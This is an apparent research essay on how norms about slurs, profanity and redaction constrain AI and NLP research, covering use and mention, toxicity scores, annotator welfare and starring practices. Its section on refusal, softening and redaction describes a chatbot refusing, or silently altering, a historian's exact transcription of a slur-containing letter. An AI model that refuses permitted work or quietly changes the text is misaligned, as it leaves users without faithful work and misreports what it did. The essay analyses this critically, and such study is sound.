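# How researchers' own content norms constrain the study of offensive language in AI

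## Offensive words and the stages of research that handle them

Researchers who study slurs, swearing and hate speech in AI systems have to handle the words themselves, and norms govern which words they test, what they may ask other people to read, what they may print and how they share data. For example, a team might want to know whether a chatbot will quote a slur for a historian who works from old letters. The team must decide whether to type the word into the chatbot, whether to show the answers to annotators (the people who label texts for a study), whether to print the word in the paper, and whether to release the test so that others can repeat it. If it tests a milder word instead, it learns how the chatbot treats that word but very little about how it treats the slur.

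Mild swear words appear in full here, and well-known slurs appear under their usual euphemisms, such as "the n-word". Starred letters appear only where the written form itself is being discussed. Readers need to know which word is meant, but they rarely need to see a slur spelled out to know that.

### Slurs, profanity and toxicity

A slur is a word that demeans people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by race, religion or sexual orientation. The n-word is the best-known English example. Profanity is swearing or vulgar language, and it need not target any group. For example, "the fucking printer is broken" demeans nobody.

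Negating a sentence removes the offense of an ordinary insult, but not of a slur. "Steve is not a bastard" does not insult Steve, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* points out. In *Inflammatory Language*, the philosopher Ernie Lepore (2024) uses "mudblood", the Harry Potter books' slur for wizards with non-wizard parents, in place of real slurs throughout the paper. "Hermione is not a mudblood" offends as much as "Hermione is a mudblood", because it still demeans the group even though it spares Hermione. Even "I love mudbloods!" offends, so a friendly sentence is poor evidence that the slur in it is harmless.

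Researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language) often treat profanity and slurs as one category. In *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing*, Nozza and Hovy (2022) count any word with highly offensive or vulgar connotations as profanity, including slurs, and complain that the field has no clear definition. But they recognize a hierarchy, in which "fuck" is often socially acceptable and the n-word usually is not. A finding about how models handle "profanity" may therefore concern either end of that scale, and readers have to check the word list to find out which.

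A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves, in pride or solidarity. "Queer", as in "queer studies", is the standard example, though outsiders now use it too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between pride reclamation, which presents the word as an acceptable name for the group, and insular reclamation, which expresses camaraderie between members while the word stays unacceptable as a name for them. The paper classes the n-word as insular. Even members of the group find it very hard to tell the kinds apart in a social media post shown on its own. When the paper's annotators judged what kind of reclamation, if any, a post contained, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.05 for the n-word and 0.18 for the b-word. Only 21 people completed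 the task, and they saw no sign of who had written the posts, so some of the disagreement probably comes from missing context.

Researchers call text toxic when people are likely to find it rude, hateful or abusive. In practice, toxicity is usually a score between 0 and 1 from a classifier, a program trained on human-labeled examples. "You people are vermin" might score 0.9, and a researcher with a cutoff of 0.5 would call it toxic. The score depends heavily on the classifier. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, contains only examples that its makers treat as harmless, but at the 0.5 cutoff one classifier marked 7.81 percent of them as toxic and another marked 31.16 percent. Examples with reclaimed slurs received the highest scores. The underlying definitions don't help much either. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (2023) compares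 the definitions in 23 papers and finds that they overlap heavily.

### Use and mention

Using a word means applying it to someone or something, while mentioning it means talking about the word itself, as in quotation or a dictionary. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word, and "'Bananas' has 7 letters", which mentions it. When a historian quotes a letter in which a landlord used a slur about his tenants, the historian is mentioning the slur. Journalists, teachers and courts also need to mention words because they have to report what somebody said.

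Language models have had trouble distinguishing the use of hateful language from its mention. Gligorić and colleagues collected hateful statements and expert replies that quoted and rebutted them, then asked models whether each text used or mentioned the hateful language. GPT-4, the most accurate model they tested, mistook 20 percent of the mentions for uses, plus or minus about nine points. The mistake also led to more false flags. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 flagged 15.78 percent of the harmless replies as harmful when it had misread mention as use, and 4.54 percent when it had not. Those models are now old, but the experiment gives a plausible mechanism for the historian's problem, since a system that doesn't recognize quotation will treat the historian like the landlord.

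Lepore argues that merely mentioning an offensive word, without using it, can offend, even in a sentence like "'mudblood' has 8 letters." When the *New York Times* published an essay in 2021 that spelled out the n-word to discuss its history, the editors attached a disclaimer. Lepore argues that the offense comes from a word's standard articulation, meaning its usual spelling or sound, and has little to do with its meaning. This would explain why an unrelated English adverb and a common Mandarin word for "that" have both caused offense by sounding like the n-word. It would also explain the use of asterisks, since "mudbl**d" is a non-standard articulation and loses much of its force even though everybody can read it.

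The philosopher Louise Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that the sounds and spellings offend because people recognize them as a particular word. This view easily explains why a misheard word can offend, since the listener believes that somebody has said the slur. I think it is harder to explain why asterisks soften a slur that readers still recognize, unless the asterisks also signal that the writer is keeping a distance from it.

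An experiment in *Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2024) gives that idea some support. It compared Italian slurs and insults in plain statements, direct quotation, partial quotation and indirect speech ("X said that Y is an S"). Every form of reporting made the words seem less offensive, but none removed the offense. Slurs, but not insults, seemed more offensive in indirect speech than in direct quotation. The researchers hypothesize that speakers rely on quotation marks to dissociate themselves from a slur. If so, a chatbot that gives the historian an exact, clearly marked quotation will offend less than one that works the slur into its own paraphrase. *Beyond the Conversation* (2021) raises a longer-term worry, that slurs in controlled settings still help to normalize them in uncontrolled ones. A study of single sentences cannot test for an effect that accumulates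 over time.

### Refusal, softening and redaction

Avoidance is any way a model keeps from producing an offensive word. Suppose the historian uploads a landlord's letter from 1931 that contains the n-word and asks for an exact transcription. In refusal, the model declines the task altogether. The chatbot might reply only that it cannot transcribe hateful language. In softening, the model does the task but substitutes a milder word without being asked. It might return the whole letter with "Black tenants" in place of the slur, without mentioning the change. In redaction, the model hides the word, for instance by replacing it with "n*****" or the placeholder [SLUR].

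The historian will notice a refusal at once and can usually restore a starred word. The softened letter is a bigger problem because it reads like a faithful transcription and may end up in a book as one. It is also the easiest form for a research team to miss, since finding it requires comparing the output with the original word by word. A team that counts only refusals will record the softened letter as a success.

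### From the choice of words to the release of data

Chance and colleagues describe their procedure in detail in *IYKYK*, which makes the study convenient to follow from start to finish. They wanted to know how members of three communities judge reclaimed slurs, and whether an automated system's judgments match theirs.

The first stage is choosing the words, and the relevant norm is a shared sense of which words are suitable to study. The team picked the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here the anti-gay slur, not "fuck"), and acknowledged that each targeted community has faced other slurs. This choice determines a study's coverage, the share of relevant words it includes. It can also carry over into later research. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, later tested eight systems based on large language models on the same 300 posts, and therefore on the same three words.

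The next stage is collecting text, where privacy rules and ethics boards apply. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is an institution's committee that reviews research on people. The team gathered about 12,000 posts through the developer interface of X, formerly Twitter, added examples from older datasets, and removed links and user names. Its IRB classed the study as exempt.

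At the labeling stage, researchers also limit what annotators should have to read. Chance and colleagues screened out volunteers who were uncomfortable with the task, let the rest withdraw at any time, gave them about two weeks, and encouraged them to take breaks. Of 54 people who answered the first survey, 21 finished. The team does not break down the reasons, though lack of time must explain some of the loss. Discomfort could also leave gaps in the labels. One annotator who worked on the b-word posts did not feel comfortable judging those that also contained other slurs or named groups the annotator did not belong to. These protections are hard to object to, but they affect whose judgments reach the dataset.

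When the team tests a model, the norm is to minimize exposure to offensive text. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, suggest that programmers build their code with dummy data and bring in the real text only once they need it. Testing does eventually require the real text. Chance and colleagues, for example, could not have relied on placeholders when they ran their posts through Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, and compared its scores with the share of annotators who would report each post as hate speech. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider, so the scorer behaved much as if every author were an outsider.

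At publication, authors decide what to redact and whether to add a content warning. The *IYKYK* team censored the slurs in its printed examples with asterisks but left "fucked up" unchanged, which fits the hierarchy that Nozza and Hovy describe. At the last stage, release, authors determine who can check the result by posting their data openly, withholding it, or choosing gated release, which gives the data only to people who apply, identify themselves or accept conditions.

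Kirk and colleagues identify three groups that these norms protect: people represented in the data, people who work with it, and people who read the research. They also distinguish harmful text that researchers seek out, as in a study of hate speech, from harmful text they come across while doing other work, such as building a translation system. Their guidelines focus on the first case, though researchers in the second may be less prepared for what they find.

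### Written rules, unwritten rules and company policies

Some of these norms are written down. One workshop on online abuse has a policy on printing slurs, and some conferences require a checklist on responsible research with each submission. Other norms are unwritten expectations. Kirk and colleagues illustrate one with an invented review, in which the reviewer acknowledges the paper's warning but still finds the quoted hate speech uncomfortable and tells the authors to confine themselves to their methods. This is an example of what researchers fear, not an actual case, but the fear is reasonable because reviewers can mark a paper down for its examples or propose that the organizers reject it without full review. Researchers who have followed every written rule may still cut an example before submitting, without anyone outside the team knowing.

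Pressure also comes from outside the field. Kirk and colleagues describe a paper on online misogyny whose authors faced abuse, doxxing and complaints to their funders. Such attacks give researchers a reason to choose their topics, as well as their examples, carefully.

AI companies and social media platforms have their own norms, which researchers cannot waive. One example is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) forbids its models to generate slurs and other hateful content against protected groups, but allows references to such content in critical, analytical or educational contexts. This is close to the distinction between use and mention, except that the mention also needs proper framing. In one example, a user asks for a sample of extremist propaganda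 and an explanation of its harm. The acceptable answer labels the quotation as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it, while the unacceptable one reproduces the same line without critical context. The spec also has the model translate, summarize or classify sensitive text that the user supplies, provided the model adds no new disallowed material. Transcribing the historian's letter looks like the same kind of task, so if an OpenAI model softens the letter, the written policy is probably not the whole explanation.

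Moderation systems, which decide what users may post, follow still other policies. Chance and Chang note that the policy for Google's ShieldGemma explicitly lists racial slurs, whereas Meta's policy for LlamaGuard 3 prohibits content that demeans people for their personal characteristics, a rule that should allow reclaimed slurs. None of the systems they examined agreed reliably with the community's own annotators. Platforms also restrict research more directly. A team that collects posts through X's developer interface gets only what the platform has left online and agrees to share. Companies also withdraw tools. Perspective API, which produced the scores in the *IYKYK* study and many earlier ones, is now deprecated, which will make those scores harder to reproduce.

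## Arguments for and against printing offensive words

Arguments about printing offensive words usually assume that somebody will read the words, but a test prompt may have no reader. Suppose a team puts the landlord's letter, including the n-word, into a prompt that asks for an exact transcription. One program sends the prompt to ten chatbots, and another searches the answers for the word. Someone has to enter the slur once, but after that hardly anybody needs to look at it. Some arguments that are strong for a printed example are weak for this prompt, and a few are stronger.

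### Whom redaction protects

Kirk and colleagues make a detailed case for caution. They argue that harmful text is a harm in itself as well as a cause of further harm, and they discuss the people it can reach.

A dataset can harm the people represented in it through both what it contains and what it omits. A group may appear too often in a bad light, which Kirk and colleagues call hyper-visibility, while its ordinary experiences hardly appear at all. A paper that prints twenty abusive posts about Muslims and nothing else about them gives its readers the same skewed picture. Kirk and colleagues support their concern about repetition with a finding that exposure to a false headline makes people more likely to accept its claim, even when they know it is false. This finding supports care in printing stereotypes more than it supports replacing a slur's letters with asterisks, because stereotypes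 make claims, as headlines do, and a single slur mostly doesn't.

People who work with the data risk vicarious trauma from repeated exposure. Redacting the published paper comes too late to help most of them, since the annotators and programmers have already seen the text. It can spare the authors a little exposure, because they reread the examples as they write.

Redaction in print helps readers most directly. Kirk and colleagues apply the distinction between sought and unsought harmful text to researchers, but it is useful for readers too. Someone who opens a paper on hate speech detection expects hate speech and can prepare for it, but an unexplained slur in a machine translation paper is harder to justify because readers don't expect it. Nozza and Hovy add that people who don't want to read such examples should still be able to do research on hate speech, especially members of targeted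 groups and victims of abuse. This is probably the best reason to redact in print, because a field that studies abuse will do worse work if the people who know most about it stay away. Hiding one letter is also only a minor inconvenience for most readers.

Kirk and colleagues call it untenable to avoid all research that risks harm, because many datasets already contain harmful content. They think the safest course is to print no examples, but they accept that some explanations need them. One of their suggestions for those cases is a placeholder, as in "I hate [IDENTITY]", which keeps the grammar and some of the meaning.

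A placeholder in the test prompt would ruin the experiment, because a chatbot that transcribes "[SLUR]" might not transcribe the slur itself. The prompt also has no readers to protect. The remaining risk falls on the team, because somebody will probably have to read a sample of the answers to check whether the chatbot softened the letter or refused to transcribe it. The team can reduce that risk by sharing out the reading, without changing the prompt.

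### Authors mistaken for the people they quote

Printing offensive words can also damage an author's reputation. Kirk and colleagues warn that careless reading, an ambiguous layout or quotation out of context can make an example look like the author's own opinion. They therefore want authors to mark every harmful example in the same visible way, for instance with a watermark.

They also document harassment. After one paper on gender bias appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, its lead author faced a wave of misogynistic attacks on Twitter. The paper on online misogyny led to doxxing of its authors, complaints to their funders, time-wasting freedom of information requests, attacks from politicians and hostile articles in the national press. These cases are serious, but they are weak evidence for redaction. Nothing in the account suggests that printed words upset the attackers,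 who seem to have objected to the research itself, so redaction would not have placated them.

A case from feminist research supports the same conclusion. Vera-Gray (2016), in *‘Talk about a cunt with too much idle time’*, describes abuse by men's rights activists against a project on women's experiences of intrusion by strange men in public. The paper focuses on recruitment, before a project has any findings to print, and its title quotes the abuse without censoring it.

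Sometimes the word itself, or one that sounds like it, does provoke a backlash. Crespo-Fernández (2025), in *Taboo language research in the new millennium*, mentions a white professor at the University of Southern California who, by this account, was suspended in 2020 for saying a Chinese word that sounds like an English slur, though the professor had not mentioned the slur itself. Researchers who hear of such a case may reasonably doubt that good intentions will be enough to protect them.

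This worry applies to the test prompt more than one might expect. A slur quoted in a paper has paragraphs of explanation around it, but the same slur in a code file, under a programmer's name, may have none, and anyone can screenshot it. A comment at the top of the file explaining why the slur is there would help a good deal.

### Papers as training text

Nozza and Hovy point out that when researchers study language, reporting on it comes close to producing it. Papers are freely available online, and developers train language models on text from the internet. A slur printed in a paper may therefore end up in a model's training data without the accompanying warning, and each printed copy makes the word slightly more frequent online.

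They do not measure the effect, and for common slurs it must be small. The law professor Eugene Volokh, on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counts more than 10,000 appearances of the n-word in court cases. Research papers add few copies compared with that total, and fewer still compared with the rest of the internet. The effect also depends on what a model learns from those copies. A clearly labeled quotation in a paper mentions a slur without using it. The models that Gligorić and colleagues tested often mistook mention for use, so training on such quotations might even do some good, though nobody appears to have tested this. The argument against printing is stronger for a rare or newly coined slur, since a widely read paper could account for a noticeable share of its appearances and teach it to people who had never seen it.

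A prompt that researchers send privately to a chatbot adds nothing to the public internet. If they later publish the prompt, the more pressing problem is that developers may train new models on it. The prompt would then no longer test how those models handle an unfamiliar request.

### Exact quotation and readers who cannot decode asterisks

The best-known argument for printing abuse in full comes from the media scholar Emma Jane's 2014 article "'Back to the kitchen, cunt': speaking the unspeakable about online misogyny". As Nozza and Hovy restate it, researchers should report the whole message because euphemisms and generic descriptions cannot convey its hostility. For example, "she received offensive comments" could describe a rude remark about a haircut or a detailed rape threat, so a reader who sees only that description may wonder why the woman closed her account.

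In a conclusion quoted on a Middlebury course page, Jane gives six reasons for scholars to confront what she calls "gendered e-bile – in all its unexpurgated ugliness". The abuse has become a dominant tone of internet discourse, it tends to generate more of itself, and people would find it unacceptable in other public settings. It also causes suffering and probably drives people offline, it reveals how many people still hold misogynist views, and scholars have paid it too little attention. Most of these are reasons to study the abuse, and a scholar could accept them all and still replace a vowel with an asterisk when quoting it. The reason about misogynist views comes closest to requiring the exact words, because the wording is much of the evidence.

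The book *Sexual Harassment Online* agrees with Jane and blames the lack of research on the uncivil words that such research has to include. It acknowledges the risk of repeating abuse but prints the abuse anyway, leaving out the abusers' names to avoid giving them another platform. This compromise protects a different party than the typical one in NLP papers, which is to hide the offensive word.

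Jane's argument is much stronger against euphemism than against asterisks, because "c*nt" conveys nearly all the hostility of the full word to a reader who recognizes it. Nozza and Hovy can therefore cite Jane with approval and still recommend light redaction as the best compromise.

Some readers will not recognize a redacted word. Nozza and Hovy, neither of whom is a native English speaker, say they have both had this problem. Schools do not teach swear words, and search engines are little help when letters are missing. They give "p*cker" as an example that takes advanced English to decode, and invite English speakers to try starred insults in Danish, German or Italian. Older native speakers may also fail to recognize a redacted slur if it is new. Redaction makes a paper more bearable for some readers but excludes others, and an author cannot easily tell which group is larger.

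Researchers also need the exact wording to repeat a study. This argument is strongest for the test prompt, because changing the prompt changes the test. Nozza and Hovy cite several studies from 2016 to 2019 in which language tools ignored starred words or treated them as unknown. Current models can probably decode "n*****" in an old letter, but a model asked to transcribe the letter could correctly copy the asterisks, and the researchers still wouldn't know whether it would write the slur.

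However, other researchers can repeat the study without the slur appearing in the body of the paper. They need the exact prompt, which can be in a data file, and readers need to know which word the team tested. Printing "the n-word" and providing the file meets both needs.

### Whether mentioning a slur offends

A defender of printing might say that researchers only mention slurs, and that mentioning them is harmless. Most philosophers in this debate agree that a mentioned slur can offend, but they disagree about why. The reason affects whether replacing letters with asterisks can be expected to prevent offense.

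In 2013 Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued against the idea that slurs offend because of their meaning. As *Offending by mentioning* summarizes the argument, derogatory meaning cannot be the whole explanation, because slurs still offend inside quotation marks. Anderson and Lepore proposed instead that slurs are prohibited words. Using one breaks a social ban, which offends people who care about the ban, and the ban also covers quotation.

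Critics of the view that slurs offend because they are banned object that people presumably banned these words because something was already wrong with them. A ban alone also doesn't distinguish slurs from profanity. Someone who says "fucker" at a funeral has broken a rule but has not demeaned anyone's race or religion. Other critics argue that a slur's derogatory meaning can affect a reader psychologically even inside quotation marks, much as a vivid description of food can make someone hungry. They add that slurs create and reinforce hostile attitudes toward a group, which a theory about broken rules does not explain.

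Lepore later replaced the ban with the account based on a word's standard articulation. *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations* (Lepore, 2022) attributes the effect to negative associations that the articulation triggers. Antony argues that the rival account, based on recognizing the word, better explains how people pick up and use slurs naively, and how words become or stop being slurs.

Asterisks fit Lepore's later view more easily than Antony's, and the older theories also differ on whether they work. If a slur offends because it breaks a ban, asterisks work as long as the community accepts them as compliance, and the community could also exempt researchers. If a slur offends because of its meaning, asterisks should do little to reduce the offense for a reader who decodes them at once. The experiment by Cepollaro and colleagues doesn't show whether asterisks reduce offense, because it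 tested forms of quotation, not spelling.

The theories differ much less about a prompt that nobody reads. A spelling can trigger associations only in somebody who sees it, and only a reader can recognize a word or grasp its meaning. Even on the prohibition view, the person offended is someone who cares about the ban and learns that somebody has broken it. One could still hold that typing a slur is wrong even if it offends nobody, but that is a separate moral claim, and none of these accounts of offense establishes it.

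### Quotation in law schools

This dispute has been most public in law schools. In *Quoting Epithets in the Classroom and Beyond*, Kennedy and Volokh (2020) ask whether professors may quote slurs in class. Kennedy is a Harvard scholar of race and law, and Volokh himself caused a controversy by quoting a slur. Their cases include a professor who quoted the defendants' speech from *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a leading free speech case about a Ku Klux Klan rally, and another who quoted a statement attributed to Patrick Henry in a legal history class.

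Their main argument, in the excerpt on The Volokh Conspiracy's *The New Taboo*, is that law schools should be able to quote epithets because they train students to be lawyers and judges, who routinely quote them when the facts of a case include them. Why Evolution Is True's *When, if ever, can you use the “n-word”?* (2020), a blog post on their work, lists Thurgood Marshall, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor among the judges whose opinions spell out the n-word. According to the post, judges do so because they insist on accuracy and an abbreviation distorts the offense. In a letter to colleagues on The Volokh Conspiracy, Kennedy says that demands for "bowdlerization" will get "no deference".

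Other law professors and deans disagree. After a Rutgers student quoted the n-word from a case, the faculty discussed a voluntary ban on speaking racial epithets in class, even when quoting court decisions. Simple Justice's *The Worst Word And The Damage Done* (2021) quotes co-dean David Lopez, who supported such a ban because the language "is hateful and can be triggering, even in the context of a case."

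Judges' practice shows that a careful profession can print slurs without endorsing them, but not that printing them is harmless. Students in a classroom, unlike readers of a court opinion, hear the word aloud, in company, and cannot easily leave. Readers of a research paper can skip a page. A test prompt is more like a court record than a classroom, because its exact words are the evidence and it has no captive audience. A researcher could therefore consistently follow Lopez in the lecture hall and Kennedy and Volokh when writing the prompt.

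### Self-restraint among scientists

If researchers hold back more than these arguments justify, it may be because they fear how other people will react. Social scientists have studied such self-restraint in other fields.

In 2002 and 2003, the sociologist Joanna Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 academics about "forbidden knowledge", meaning knowledge too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. They had approached 95 people, chosen at random and mostly from top-ranked US departments, and each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. They published first results in *Science* in 2005. CBS News reported at the time that about half the scientists felt constrained by formal limits, and even more felt constrained by unspoken rules. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) gives a fuller account.

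Of the 41 scientists, 37 disagreed that a journal should reject a paper because its results would clash with social norms. But most could name whole areas that they thought researchers in their field could not or should not study. They had learned these boundaries largely from stories about colleagues who got into trouble, and the constraint they mentioned most often was the anticipation of punishment. One addiction researcher said that studies of controlled drinking by alcoholics were ethical and common abroad but "unwise" in the United States, and described a colleague who lost state funding over one and left the field. Such stories can evidently deter many researchers who never receive a complaint themselves.

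The closest parallel to word avoidance comes from health research. In 2003 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) received from Congress a list of more than 150 scientists with NIH grants, many of whom studied sex or drug use. The NIH defended every grant and none lost its funding. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the scientists and then surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied. Of those, 51 percent said they now removed "red flag" words, such as "gay", "anal sex" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and abstracts of grant applications. One wrote of studying "women at risk" instead of sex workers.

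Most of the scientists whom Kempner interviewed called such changes cosmetic, but some complained that they made the most innovative grants harder to find in the NIH's database, just as starring out a slur makes it harder for a search engine to find. Self-censorship went beyond wording for 24 percent of respondents: 17 percent dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7 percent reframed them to be less sensitive. Hiding words and abandoning topics can therefore occur together, though the survey cannot show that one leads to the other. Its percentages should not be applied to researchers in general, because it covered only people whom politicians had already singled out, had no comparison group, and relied on self-reports.

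Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, argue that scientists often suppress research to protect colleagues or vulnerable groups, as well as themselves. The paper is a perspective article that draws on earlier data. In one national survey it cites, 34 percent of US faculty said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25 percent said they were very or extremely likely to self-censor in academic publications. It also uses 486 cases of scholars targeted for their teaching or research between 2000 and mid-2023, collected by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group that employed at least one of the paper's authors. In 64 of these cases, scholars had targeted a peer's scholarship, and nearly all of those 64 involved concerns about harm.

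The evidence has known weaknesses. In *Reply to Darlow and Gray* (2024), Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues concede that a New Zealand survey they had cited had a very low response rate and may over- or understate self-censorship. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, also by Clark's group, found that professors who were more confident in a taboo conclusion censored themselves more, which could make a field's apparent consensus misleading. But it had only 470 respondents, about a tenth of the 4,603 professors the team had emailed, according to The Psychologist. Clark also told Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023) that nobody knows whether scientists' fears of harm are accurate. Clark and colleagues cite some evidence that people tend to overestimate the harms of research and underestimate its benefits, but they propose further tests of whether scientists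 and editors do the same.

Clark and colleagues define scientific censorship as obstructing ideas for reasons other than low quality. Ordinary redaction is not censorship by this definition, because printing "the n-word" instead of the slur obstructs no idea. Leaving the slur out of a test because it would look bad is closer to censorship, since researchers then don't learn how models treat it.

None of these studies was designed to sample people who work on offensive language or test language models. Kempner and colleagues studied 41 scientists, including one computer scientist, whose field they chose for its work on matters such as encryption. Crespo-Fernández reviewed research on taboo language from 2000 to 2024, and Nozza and Hovy examined how NLP papers print profanity. Both studies relied on publications, which rarely show which words their authors considered testing and dropped.

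## How papers star out words and warn readers

Publications show how their authors print the offensive words they keep, but rarely which words they dropped. Authors can spell a slur out, star some of its letters, replace it with a placeholder or only describe it, and they can warn readers beforehand. Several groups of researchers have written guidelines on these choices. All the groups want to protect readers, but they differ widely on how much it matters that readers can still tell which word is meant.

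### One workshop's rules for authors

The Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH) is a yearly NLP meeting that began in 2017 as the Workshop on Abusive Language Online and had its present name by 2020, according to *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026). Its organizers have a policy on explicit language in the work they publish. They say that needless displays of abuse in papers should not keep people who don't want to read it out of the field. They also believe that hiding or removing abusive examples doesn't reduce the quality of most research.

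The organizers cite no study for that second reason, though it is a factual claim. It is easy to believe of a typical paper. If a team reports that its classifier catches 91 percent of hateful posts where an older one caught 88, the reader loses nothing when an example contains two asterisks. But the claim is harder to believe when a paper is about the words themselves, such as a study of which slurs a chatbot will transcribe.

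Under the policy, authors should always place a warning where readers will see it before any offensive text. In the organizers' sample warning, authors state that their report contains hateful examples for the sake of the research, that they have kept these few, and that the examples could cause distress. Authors should also star the middle letters of all slurs and swear words, as in "f**k" and "b***h". They may decide which terms to star, but readers must still be able to make out the original. The organizers' examples are slightly inconsistent, since "c*ck" keeps one of its middle letters.

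The policy also discourages using too many examples, particularly in papers that present new dictionaries or keyword lists. This is good advice for a paper that quotes fifty abusive posts where five would do, but it is riskier for a word list, because the list determines what a study covers. A reader who sees ten terms out of 400 cannot tell whether the other 390 include the n-word or are mostly mild insults. Authors can solve this problem by putting the full list in a data file, though the policy does not mention this.

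The policy dates from 2022 at the latest, when Nozza and Hovy cited it, and it still appears to be in force. In April 2022 the organizers asked in their *Final Call for Papers* (Talat, 2022) that all papers follow the workshop's policies. WOAH's call for its tenth meeting, in October 2026, contains nearly the same sentence. Neither call repeats the rules, so the organizers may have reworded them in between. They also seem to enforce the rules lightly, since in 2026 they threatened to reject papers with the wrong margins or font size without review but attached no such penalty to the policies.

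### Invented posts in place of real ones

In the most unusual part of the policy, the organizers generally advise authors not to print any online post word for word. They recommend writing a synthetic post instead, with the same grammar, vocabulary, aggressiveness and meaning as the original. For a post that reads "great, another mudblood on our street, time to sell the house", an author might print "a mudblood family next door, lovely, guess we're moving". The new version keeps the sarcasm and the slur, but nobody can find the original account by pasting the sentence into a search engine.

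The organizers require papers to replace real posts with invented ones to protect the privacy of the people who wrote them. An invented post can be just as offensive as the real one, so papers must still star out slurs. The organizers are willing to let a paper quote a real post if the person who wrote it consents, but they still ask authors to consider whether readers need the original.

The organizers acknowledge that authors who follow their advice may, intentionally or not, invent posts that support their argument better than the real ones did. For example, a team might argue that classifiers miss sarcastic abuse. Some of its real posts are probably only faintly sarcastic, but the invented post will be clearly sarcastic because the team wrote it to illustrate the point. Readers will then find the argument more convincing than the data warrant.

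The organizers' remedy is to ask colleagues to check the invented posts. That should catch carelessness, but colleagues often share the authors' expectations. A stricter check, which would take a few minutes, would be to run the real and invented posts through the same classifier and report whether the scores match.

Invented posts do the least harm when they only illustrate a dataset and all the results come from real posts. They are unsuitable for showing what a model did. If a chatbot refused to transcribe a real letter, the authors cannot print an invented letter beside the refusal, because the chatbot might have transcribed the invented one.

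Nozza and Hovy also object when researchers avoid the problem by choosing examples without profanity. They argue that scholars have a responsibility to report hate speech in its full severity. An author who invents a milder post than the original fails to meet that responsibility too, and readers are less likely to notice.

### What a search for asterisks found

The main evidence on what authors do comes from Nozza and Hovy's survey of papers from 2021. The published version, *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing Scientific Publications* (Nozza and Hovy, 2023), keeps the figures from the 2022 preprint and adds a list of the words that authors starred out most often.

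Nozza and Hovy searched the 2021 proceedings of three large NLP conferences (ACL, EACL and EMNLP) and of WOAH for the symbols "*" and "#". Where the proceedings were not available as a single file, they looked for papers with "abuse", "hate", "offensive" or "toxic" in the title or abstract. For each paper that contained profanity, they noted whether it warned readers and the languages of its offensive examples.

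Nozza and Hovy count 67 cases at ACL, 57 at WOAH, 15 at EACL and 11 at EMNLP. The total is 150, and their abstract describes a survey of 150 papers. However, the column heading calls the cases "obfuscated profanities", and WOAH published only 25 papers in 2021, according to the ACL Anthology's page for the *Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)*. The 57 WOAH cases must therefore be starred words, not papers, and the survey probably found 150 starred words in a smaller number of papers. Nozza and Hovy name about 50 papers as examples of one practice or another. On this reading, WOAH averaged more than two starred words per paper, which is high but expected for a workshop on abuse.

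Authors always used asterisks but differed in which letters they hid. They most often starred vowels. Some starred only the first vowel, others hid two letters, as in "f**king", and one paper hid the first letter, as in "*ucking". Another paper printed the phrase "All you n* and s*", which almost nobody could decode.

Starring was also inconsistent within single papers. One paper wrote the same word as "p*ssy" in one place and "pu**y" in another, and Nozza and Hovy point out that readers may take these for two different words. Several papers starred the n-word but left "whore" intact, while others starred words that are not vulgar in themselves, such as "dumb" and "queer". Some starred words contained typing errors, such as "wh*ore", which has an added asterisk but no missing letter.

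Authors starred "fuck", a fairly acceptable swear word, most often, with 20 occurrences, followed by the n-word spelled with a final "a", with 14, and the b-word, with 13. The n-word in its other spelling had 8. These counts don't show which words authors were most likely to star, because nobody counted how often they printed the same words in full.

Authors mostly left profanity in languages other than English unstarred. Nozza and Hovy suggest that researchers in a field centered on English may find foreign profanity less hurtful. If so, an Italian reader gets less protection from an Italian slur than an American gets from "f*ck". Seventeen of the papers Nozza and Hovy name, one of them by Nozza, printed profanity with no starring.

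Fewer than 20 percent of papers carried a warning. Warnings appeared before the abstract, after it, in a footnote on the first page or under the table of examples. Most papers with a warning did not star out any words, so authors seem to have treated warnings and asterisks as alternatives. Nozza and Hovy recommend using both, with an italicized warning at the end of the abstract. For memes and other images, they suggest starring out text in images that authors make themselves and reproducing images from the internet unchanged, with a notice on the first page.

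The only symbols in the survey's search were asterisks and "#", so it missed authors who write "the n-word" or "[SLUR]", describe an insult in general terms, or drop the example. It would also have missed a paper that printed "f_ck", which weakens the finding that authors always use asterisks. The survey cannot establish what share of authors redact, because the search may not find papers that spell everything out. It is much better evidence of how inconsistently authors star words, since anyone can check the examples on the page.

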